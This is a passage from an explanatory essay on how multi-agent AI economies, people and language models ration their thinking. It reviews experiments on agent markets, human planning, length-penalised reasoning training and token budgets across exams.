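Qi and colleagues mostly started with agents that couldn't complete a task alone. In mathematics, planners, executors and verifiers could each write only a short passage. In finance, each agent had one of four tools. In scientific research, chip design and distributed computing, each agent had one role. They mainly compared these groups with a single agent that could do everything.

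| Task and measure | Economy | Single unrestricted agent | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B (% correct) | Mean 43.9, best 57.0 | 51.9 | 15.9 for the economy before training |
| Financial research (% correct) | Mean 52.5, best 65.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 for agents that debate |
| Scientific research (% correct) | Mean 8.5, best 20.0 | Mean 1.8, best 5.0 | – |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 | 80.2 for a specialised method |
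| Moving data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | Mean 673, best 657 | 930 | 999 for repeated attempts by a group that doesn't evolve |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the economy's mean score was 43.9 per cent, eight points below the single agent's 51.9. Qi and colleagues report that the economy improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent and so beat the single agent, but 57.0 was the score of the best run. On their project page, they lead with 57.0 and give the mean further down. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, repeats the comparison between 57 and 51.9 without the mean.

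The market therefore made weak agents much better at mathematics, but on average they did no better than one unrestricted agent. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, rose from 4.2 to 45.1 per cent, compared with 44.3 for a single agent. If 45.1 is also a best run, the average may again be below the single agent's score.

The economy did better on average in both finance and science, but each test had only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five percentage points. Its average lead in finance was one and a half tasks. In science, it was compared with a single agent from the Group-Evolving Agents project that also improves itself. The economy's best run solved four tasks, and the agent's best run solved one.

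In chip design, the economy searched for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network and outperformed the single agent by about 9 per cent. It repeatedly found a layout that holds partial results in fast memory. Engineers already know this layout is effective, but it was not in the prompts.

The economy also did better in the cloud task, where agents improve a program that routes data. It achieved an average cost 28 per cent below that of OpenEvolve, a system in which a single coding agent repeatedly revises a program. Qi and colleagues point out that their economy ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations. But an episode could include more than 20 actions, and every agent had to check whether to wake before each one, so these counts don't show which system used less computing.

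### What made the difference

Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy in the finance task to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Mean (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No variations on successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, less than one task's worth, while removing either source of new agents lowered it by at least 19 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from a language model rewriting prompts based on what succeeded and failed, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its code. The money may still have helped by determining which agents were copied or replaced.

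In mathematics, Qi and colleagues multiplied the rent by ten, cut rewards to a fifth, and multiplied rewards by four. The mean stayed between 39.0 and 41.8, so performance did not depend on the exact settings. The order of the problems mattered more. Training from easy to hard gave a score of about 57 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent from hard to easy.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist agent with every tool would take over, by adding one to the finance economy. Its descendants multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks, then dwindled to a single agent. The populations specialising in company filings and in web search each grew to between five and eight agents. They attribute this to how the prompts evolved. The specialists' prompts gained precise checks, such as confirming that a figure came from the right fiscal year, while the generalist's prompt collected broad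 advice.

This shows that specialists can survive beside a generalist in this kind of market, but not that they are better overall. Qi and colleagues tracked the number of agents of each kind, which doesn't measure whether the answers improved. In mathematics, a single unrestricted agent also beat the average economy of specialists. Splitting up the work probably helps more when the work divides naturally, as it does between searching filings and searching the web.

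### Firms inside markets

Most people in a market economy work for organisations that run by command. A company may hire a cleaning contractor on the open market, but the contractor assigns corridors to its cleaners without holding an auction. The online essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* presents this reliance on command as a difficulty for people who defend free markets on the grounds that planning can't solve the same problems. The difficulty also applies to a mind built out of a market. The essay calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because it compares offers but someone still has to work out what to offer.

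The essay attributes this to competition giving too little information. A firm that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would have one bit of feedback on millions of decisions. A planner with a model of its environment can trace a result back to the decisions that caused it. In one simple balancing task, a learner with such a model needs as few as 10 attempts, while standard trial-and-error methods can struggle to succeed in 10,000. But planning can fail because the model or goal is wrong, or because the calculations take too long. The essay therefore recommends using a fast inner method for most of the learning and slow outer competition to eliminate inner methods that have gone wrong.

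Several of the experiments fit this view. The Hayek machine stopped improving on Rubik's cube when the next useful piece of code was too long to find by mutation, a problem no auction could solve. In Economy of Minds, a language model does all the reasoning, and competition only selects among its prompts. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh themselves suggest a hybrid that trains a network in the usual way and uses a market only when changing the network's structure seems worthwhile.

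Blocks World is the best counterexample. There the market did much more than check the results of planning, since each auction chose the next step and the agents were short programs that couldn't have solved a large problem alone. Selection should also work better in economies of programs than in real ones, because programs can copy themselves accurately. The essay points out that successful firms can't, which is why firms don't evolve much.

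### Thinking or acting

In Blocks World, the Hayek machine auctions the right to act. As in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, agents do most of their computation before anyone wins. The auction avoids some of this computation by not running the program of any agent with too little money to beat the highest bid so far. The tax on instructions also lets an agent that computes less replace an equally good one that computes more. This limits computation over many generations, but it doesn't let the system decide that a particular problem deserves more thought.

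The distinction is less clear when the actions are internal. In the maze, agents earned money by setting a bit of memory. Chang and colleagues' method can also choose which function to apply next in a calculation, so the auction selects computations directly. In Economy of Minds, many of the actions in mathematics and science are reasoning steps. The auction determines which kind of reasoning comes next, and the process can end when no agent wakes.

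The amount of reasoning varied from task to task. An early success on a physics problem took ten steps, including three rounds of checking. A later success on a protein purification problem took three steps and received full marks, even though the economy still contained agents that specialised in checking. By then, the agent that did the derivations had evolved a prompt with an instruction to check its own work. In the cloud task, one improvement took four steps, while a more difficult episode took 22.

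The cloud task also produced something close to an estimate of the value of a computation. Each test of a program used up part of a limited budget, and early agents wasted tests on changes that made no difference. The first rewrite of the testing agent's prompt added a rule to run lightweight checks first and request a full test only if there was a real chance of improvement. Nobody had designed this rule into the economy. It is explicit meta-reasoning, since the agent judges whether a computation is worthwhile before running it, but it is done by one agent rather than a central overseer.

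The economy doesn't charge agents for most of their computation. An agent pays the same rent however much it writes, and every agent also has to run the language model at every step to decide whether to wake. With 14 agents, the three-step solution to the protein problem took about 42 of these decisions. A single agent could have used that computation for a longer attempt or for several attempts. John reports that the researchers plan to compare three uses of the same amount of computation: training a stronger model, giving one model more time on each problem, and dividing the work among many agents.

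## Measurements: how people and language models ration their thinking

The economies of programs followed rules that their builders chose. People and large language models already handle many kinds of problem, and nobody designed them around a formula for the value of a computation. Researchers can therefore test whether these fairly general systems allocate their thinking as the theory recommends.

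### Planning with visible steps

Psychologists can't observe planning directly, so they use a game in which each step of planning requires a mouse click. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* describes a version in which the player moves a cartoon spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners. Every location holds a hidden reward, and the player can pay a small fee to see it. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* compares this to looking at a map before a road trip. The player can stop clicking and start moving the spider at any time.

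Each click stands for a computation, so the game is the kind of Markov decision process used to model thinking. Researchers can compute the best policy and compare it with what people do.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, ran four experiments and analysed the play of 777 people. Players had to wait three seconds after each click instead of paying for it. In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 rounds. The spider made three moves, and each location was equally likely to hold −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Players could click only on locations next to the start or to one they had already revealed. There were eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so researchers can learn much more about how someone plans from the clicks than from the final route.

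On average, players earned 0.92 points per round less than the best policy could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. In this game, the best policy usually looks further along whichever route seems best so far. Players did this with 81.5 per cent of their clicks, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. The best policy does it less often when the charge per click is low, because it can then make enough clicks to look for an exceptional route, and an unexplored route is more likely to be exceptional. As the theory predicts, people who clicked more followed the leading route less consistently.

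People were less good at deciding when to stop. The best policy depends mainly on the best route's lead over the second best, but the players' decisions depended on this lead much less.

People could succeed in a single game through one good habit, so the second experiment used three games, with 298 people. Each game had four routes of five steps. In one game, the large rewards and losses were all at the first step of a route, so the best policy is to compare the four first steps. In another, they were all at the end, where each location held either 20 or −40 points, while every other location held 1 or −1. The early steps reveal almost nothing in that game, so the best policy is to follow one route to its end before looking at the next. In the remaining game, large amounts could be anywhere. Players changed how they searched from game to game, in line with the best policy for each. In the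 third experiment, 291 people could click wherever they liked, and when the largest amounts were at the end of the routes, people usually looked there first.

Callaway and colleagues also compared the optimal model with combinations of simpler rules, such as "stop as soon as you find a good enough route". The optimal model predicted people's clicks better in seven of the eight environments across the four experiments. Its advantage was smaller for individuals. In the first experiment, the optimal model was the best fit for 45 people, a rule of following the leading route for 41, and other models for nine. A model that calculates the value of each click as if it were the last, like Russell and Wefald's single-step agent, generally predicted people's clicks poorly.

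People probably don't calculate the optimal policy in their heads, since the calculation is demanding even for a computer. Callaway and colleagues think people may learn good strategies from practice, but say that nobody understands how they could learn them so quickly. The results therefore support the weak reading of the claim, that successful agents behave as if something were rationing their thinking, but don't show that people represent the value of a computation.

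### Can a cost explain anything?

In one version of the third experiment, large amounts could be anywhere, and the optimal model had no preference between looking one step ahead and two. People strongly preferred to start with the nearer step, which did them little harm. 92.4 per cent of their clicks were on a location whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal model. The fourth experiment, with 93 people, found the same preference in a task where participants planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They looked up cities out of order only 7.2 per cent of the time, but did so more often when it was more valuable.

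Callaway and colleagues included a preference for planning forwards in their models and estimated its strength from the data. The optimal model then predicted the road-trip planners best, but without the preference, a simple rule of examining the nearest cities first did better.

Critics of this research object that a scientist who is free to choose how heavily to penalise thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Suppose one player clicks three times and another clicks twelve times. Both may be planning perfectly if the first values the time each click takes at 2 points and the second values it at 0.1 points. Nobody can observe these values directly, so the number of clicks doesn't show whether either player plans well. The scientist can also remove a departure from the model by adding a new penalty, such as one for the effort of thinking about events out of order. The critics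 add that laboratory tasks are among the simplest that people face, so good planning there may not carry over to ordinary life.

Supporters of the approach concede much of this. They describe the assumption that people use their minds optimally as a way to find hypotheses, and accept that its successes can show that it is useful, but not that it is true. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends the method on the grounds that models which assume more rationality are easier to prove wrong, so it makes sense to start with the most rational model and weaken it only when it doesn't fit the data. That is a good reason to try such models first, but it doesn't make the final model true. Researchers continue to find new uses for the approach. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reading.

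The objection is weaker against the main results on clicking. With one main adjustable cost per person, the model has to predict where that person clicks, in what order, and when they stop. Callaway and colleagues also tested its predictions on data they had held back. The objection is stronger against the forward preference, which they added because the original model didn't fit. The road trip was a useful check because it was a new task, though they re-estimated the preference's strength there.

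### Rewarding accuracy minus length

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and producing each token takes computation. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the length of that reasoning is a rough measure of how much they think.

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training:

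```
reward  =  log P(correct answer | question, reasoning)
           −  log P(correct answer | question)
           −  γ · log(number of tokens in the reasoning)
```

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning increases the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The third is a penalty, weighted by γ = 0.1.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A chain of 50 tokens raises this to 0.8, and a chain of 200 tokens raises it to 0.85. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 1.00 and 0.92, so the shorter chain is better even though it leaves the model slightly less sure. If the probability starts at 0.9 and 50 tokens raise it to 0.95, the reward is −0.34, so the model would do better to answer without reasoning.

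For each training question, the model generated four chains of reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues kept the correct chain with the highest reward, trained the model on it, and repeated the process with more questions. They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that uses a similar loop but selects chains only for correctness. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

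| Model | STaR: accuracy (%) | STaR: tokens | With length cost: accuracy (%) | With length cost: tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-2 | 63.2 | 157 | 64.7 | 123 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.9 | 120 | 64.4 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 157 | 60.5 | 114 |

The models wrote 20 to 27 per cent less than when trained with STaR, and 36 to 37 per cent less than untrained models that saw worked examples. The differences in accuracy from STaR are within the margin of error. All the methods, including those without a length penalty, led to shorter reasoning on easier questions, so the penalty can't fully explain why the length of reasoning varied with difficulty.

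The experiment used small models from before long reasoning became common, but it shows how a trained model can ration its thinking without estimating the value of a computation. The formula requires the correct answer and the finished reasoning, which only the training program has. The training program uses the formula to select habits, which the model keeps after training.

### Choosing how long to think

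Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model that must start every response with "NoThink", "Short" or "Long" to show how much thinking it has chosen to do. A correct answer in Long mode always gets a reward of 1. In NoThink mode the reward starts at 1.3 and falls with every token, and in Short mode it starts at 1.2 and falls more slowly. NoThink therefore gives the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those up to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. During training, a NoThink answer over 1,024 tokens or a Short answer over 3,000 counted as wrong.

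They used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and trained it three times on competition mathematics. After training, its average response on 500 new problems fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, or 41 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The untrained model scored 0.807 when given the same instruction to choose a mode, and compared with that score the loss is 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.4.

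The model chose NoThink for most of the easiest problems and Long for most of the hardest, although it had no access to the difficulty ratings. To test whether this choice was useful, Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used one mode. Judging by these versions' results, a fixed amount of thinking would take 27 per cent more tokens to reach the same accuracy.

On school arithmetic, the model used 76 per cent fewer tokens than before training. On problems from a difficult competition, it used only 12 per cent fewer, because nearly all of them needed long reasoning, and it did no better than a fixed mode.

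In an earlier attempt, Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model to choose between two modes on a number puzzle, but within 50 training steps it always chose the same one. The model had nothing to gain from choosing because correct solutions were short at every level of difficulty and more reasoning didn't solve the remaining puzzles.

### One budget for a whole exam

In these experiments, each problem has its own token budget. Students in an exam have a harder task, because time spent on one question leaves less for the rest. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven language models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models saw every question and its points at the start, and could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them.

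A good strategy accounts for points per token. If one question is worth 10 points and takes 1,000 tokens, while another is worth 15 and takes 5,000, the first earns 10 points per thousand tokens and the second only 3. The model has to estimate how many tokens each question will take.

Fan and colleagues measured how closely the models' behaviour followed three features of the questions. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The figures are averages over the seven models.

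| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position in the exam and order of work | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Position in the exam and tokens spent | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty and tokens spent | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points and tokens spent | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used up their tokens on the early ones. Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect shrank as more questions shared the budget. The number of points a question was worth hardly affected how many tokens it got. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they are working on a question and don't plan for it.

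The five smaller models did serious work on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40 per cent in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, one of two newer models in the study, reached 23 per cent. To test whether the models picked the right questions, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, the models picked the questions with the most points per token no more often than chance. They used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the large budget. Some of this was unavoidable, because a model can't always predict that it will fail.

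When the easiest questions carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower if the hard questions came first. Telling models to plan their budget helped the five smaller models spread their tokens, and in the longest exams they worked on 54 per cent of the questions instead of 40. But they gave no more weight to points than before.

Fan and colleagues also tried giving each question an equal share of the tokens in a separate session. When the models divided the budget themselves, they did 2.6 percentage points better on average with 5 questions, but all seven models did worse with 20 questions, by an average of 5.0 points. Part of that difference may come from the separate sessions, which also stop one question from interfering with another.

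### Learning what to skip

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do better at this. Each test had three mathematics questions, to be answered in a fixed order, and a total budget of 1,024 or 512 tokens. Before each question, the model either predicted the length of a solution (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more) or said it would skip the question. The model first learned from examples labelled with the number of tokens that solutions had taken. It then practised on whole tests, where an answer earned a point only if both it and the predicted length were correct.

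For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained another version in two similar stages without cost predictions. These are average scores out of 3 when the harder questions came first:

| Version | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained without cost predictions | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Trained with cost predictions | 1.12 | 0.93 |

All the practice tests had a budget of 1,024 tokens. The version that predicted its costs did slightly worse than the other version at that budget, but much better when the budget was halved. Similarly, the two chess programs with and without an explicit meta level play alike on their usual hardware but differ when they have less time. The token-budget result is some of the most direct evidence that representing the cost of a computation helps an agent adapt, though it comes from one small model.

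Some of the improvement had nothing to do with rationing. Even with 4,096 tokens for three questions, the fully trained model scored 1.13 and the untrained one 0.64. But with only 512 tokens, the trained model's score fell by about a fifth and the untrained model's by about three quarters.

Zhao and colleagues also report a form of regret, which compares a model's score with the score it gets when the same questions are ordered from easy to hard. With a budget of 512 tokens, putting the hard questions first reduced the trained model's score by 14 per cent and the untrained model's by 73 per cent. A model with low regret is little affected by the order of the questions, but it may still not divide its budget as well as possible.

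*TRIAGE* (2026) tests planning separately from execution. The model receives a set of tasks and a shared budget and must commit to a full allocation before attempting any task. The test scores the consequences of the plan rather than the model's stated confidence. This isolates foresight, whereas Fan and colleagues' exam also rewards a model for abandoning a question partway through when it should.

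### Pricing computation from outside the model

A separate program can decide whether a language model should think more. In *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (Li and Xu, 2027), a small controller chooses after each answer whether to stop with the most common answer so far, ask the same model again (up to ten times in all), or ask a specialist reasoning model once. It estimates each option's chance of success from the pattern of agreement among the answers, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the number of tokens it expects the option to use.

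Suppose the model has answered three times. On average, another answer takes 466 tokens and the specialist takes 4,602. The chances of success below are invented, and the prices are per thousand tokens.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected tokens | Value at a price of 0.0025 | Value at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Ask the same model up to seven more times | 0.63 | 3,262 | 0.622 | 0.467 |
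| Ask the specialist | 0.70 | 4,602 | 0.688 | 0.470 |

The controller calls the specialist at the lower price, which Li and Xu normally used, and stops at the higher one. In their experiments, raising the price reduced the number of calls on every task without retraining.

With a Llama model on competition mathematics, the system answered 80.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 59.9 per cent when it couldn't call the specialist. Much of this gain comes from having a second, better model. In a fairer comparison, against a random rule with the same access to the specialist and the same number of calls, the controller still did 12.3 percentage points better. Li and Xu's controller is close to Russell and Wefald's original design. It puts an explicit value on each computation, and it runs in almost no time because it is only three simple formulas.

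*Where Cognition Lives* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network could learn this kind of control by itself. The tiny networks, with 4 to 6 million parameters, solved puzzles about rearranging items. Some puzzles were worth eight times as much as others, and a label marked these. Even when this label was connected to the part of the network that decides when to stop, the network did not learn to spend more computation on valuable puzzles. A separate allocator, which multiplied each puzzle's worth by the estimated chance of success and subtracted a penalty for computation, raised the score from 0.546 to 0.698 with the same average computation.

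This resembles the language models' insensitivity to points, but little in the networks' training would have taught them to respond to a puzzle's worth. Worth was unrelated to a puzzle's content, and the main training objective rewarded correct answers regardless of worth. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues also gave valuable puzzles more weight in training, but this made the network worse at those puzzles. They found almost no benefit (0.0011) from knowing how much computation each puzzle needed, so adjusting effort to difficulty doesn't always help.

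### Effort settings, routers and guesses

Users of many language models can choose an effort level, such as "high" or "maximum", which changes how much the model reasons before it answers. Other products set the amount of reasoning automatically. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, ChatGPT used a router to send each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length.

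An effort setting lets a person account for how much the answer matters, which the models in the exams ignored. But the setting usually applies to a whole request, so a model with 20 questions still has to divide its effort among them. A router has to judge a request before reasoning starts, so it can't respond to signs of trouble the way Li and Xu's controller does.

Deciding not to answer is another form of control. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures it with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, and reports a "hallucination rate":

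```
hallucination rate  =  wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly
```

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20, its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50 per cent. A model that gets 95 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other five has a rate of 100 per cent, even though only 5 per cent of its answers are wrong. A model that knows far less can have a much lower rate if it usually declines when it is unsure.

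A high rate doesn't prove that a model can't tell when it is unsure, because the rate also depends on what the model's training rewarded. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.2 and declining scores 0, so a model trained on such scores should always guess. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing averages −0.6 and the model should decline.

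### If capable models ration their thinking badly

Fan and colleagues gave the exam to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and to two versions of DeepSeek-V4. They tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it is unclear whether the strongest models make the same mistakes.

If they do, this would count against one version of the generality claim, because a system that solves hard problems in many fields while ignoring what each is worth would show that breadth doesn't require good rationing across problems. Breadth could still require some kind of meta level. The same models think more about harder questions, at least in short exams, and their weights could contain other forms of control that an exam doesn't measure.

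The efficiency claim would still hold, because it concerns agents that make nearly the best use of their budget, and these models clearly don't. Their poor rationing means that they could do better with the same computation, but not that they need meta-reasoning to do so. In the 20-question exams, the models' own allocation did worse than an equal split, a fixed rule that anyone could write in one line. It is more informative to compare such rules with an agent that predicts how much computation it will need, especially on budgets it has never worked with. Zhao and colleagues' test with half the usual tokens is a small example.

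It is also plausible that models ration their thinking poorly mostly because they lack practice. Developers usually train and test them on one problem at a time, with no budget to divide between problems. Zhao and colleagues' model improved quickly once its training included whole tests with a shared budget, and it also did well on tests with four or five questions, which it had never practised. People in the click experiments also had practice, with clear feedback after every round. If larger models improve as readily, their present failures are better evidence about their training than about what general intelligence requires.
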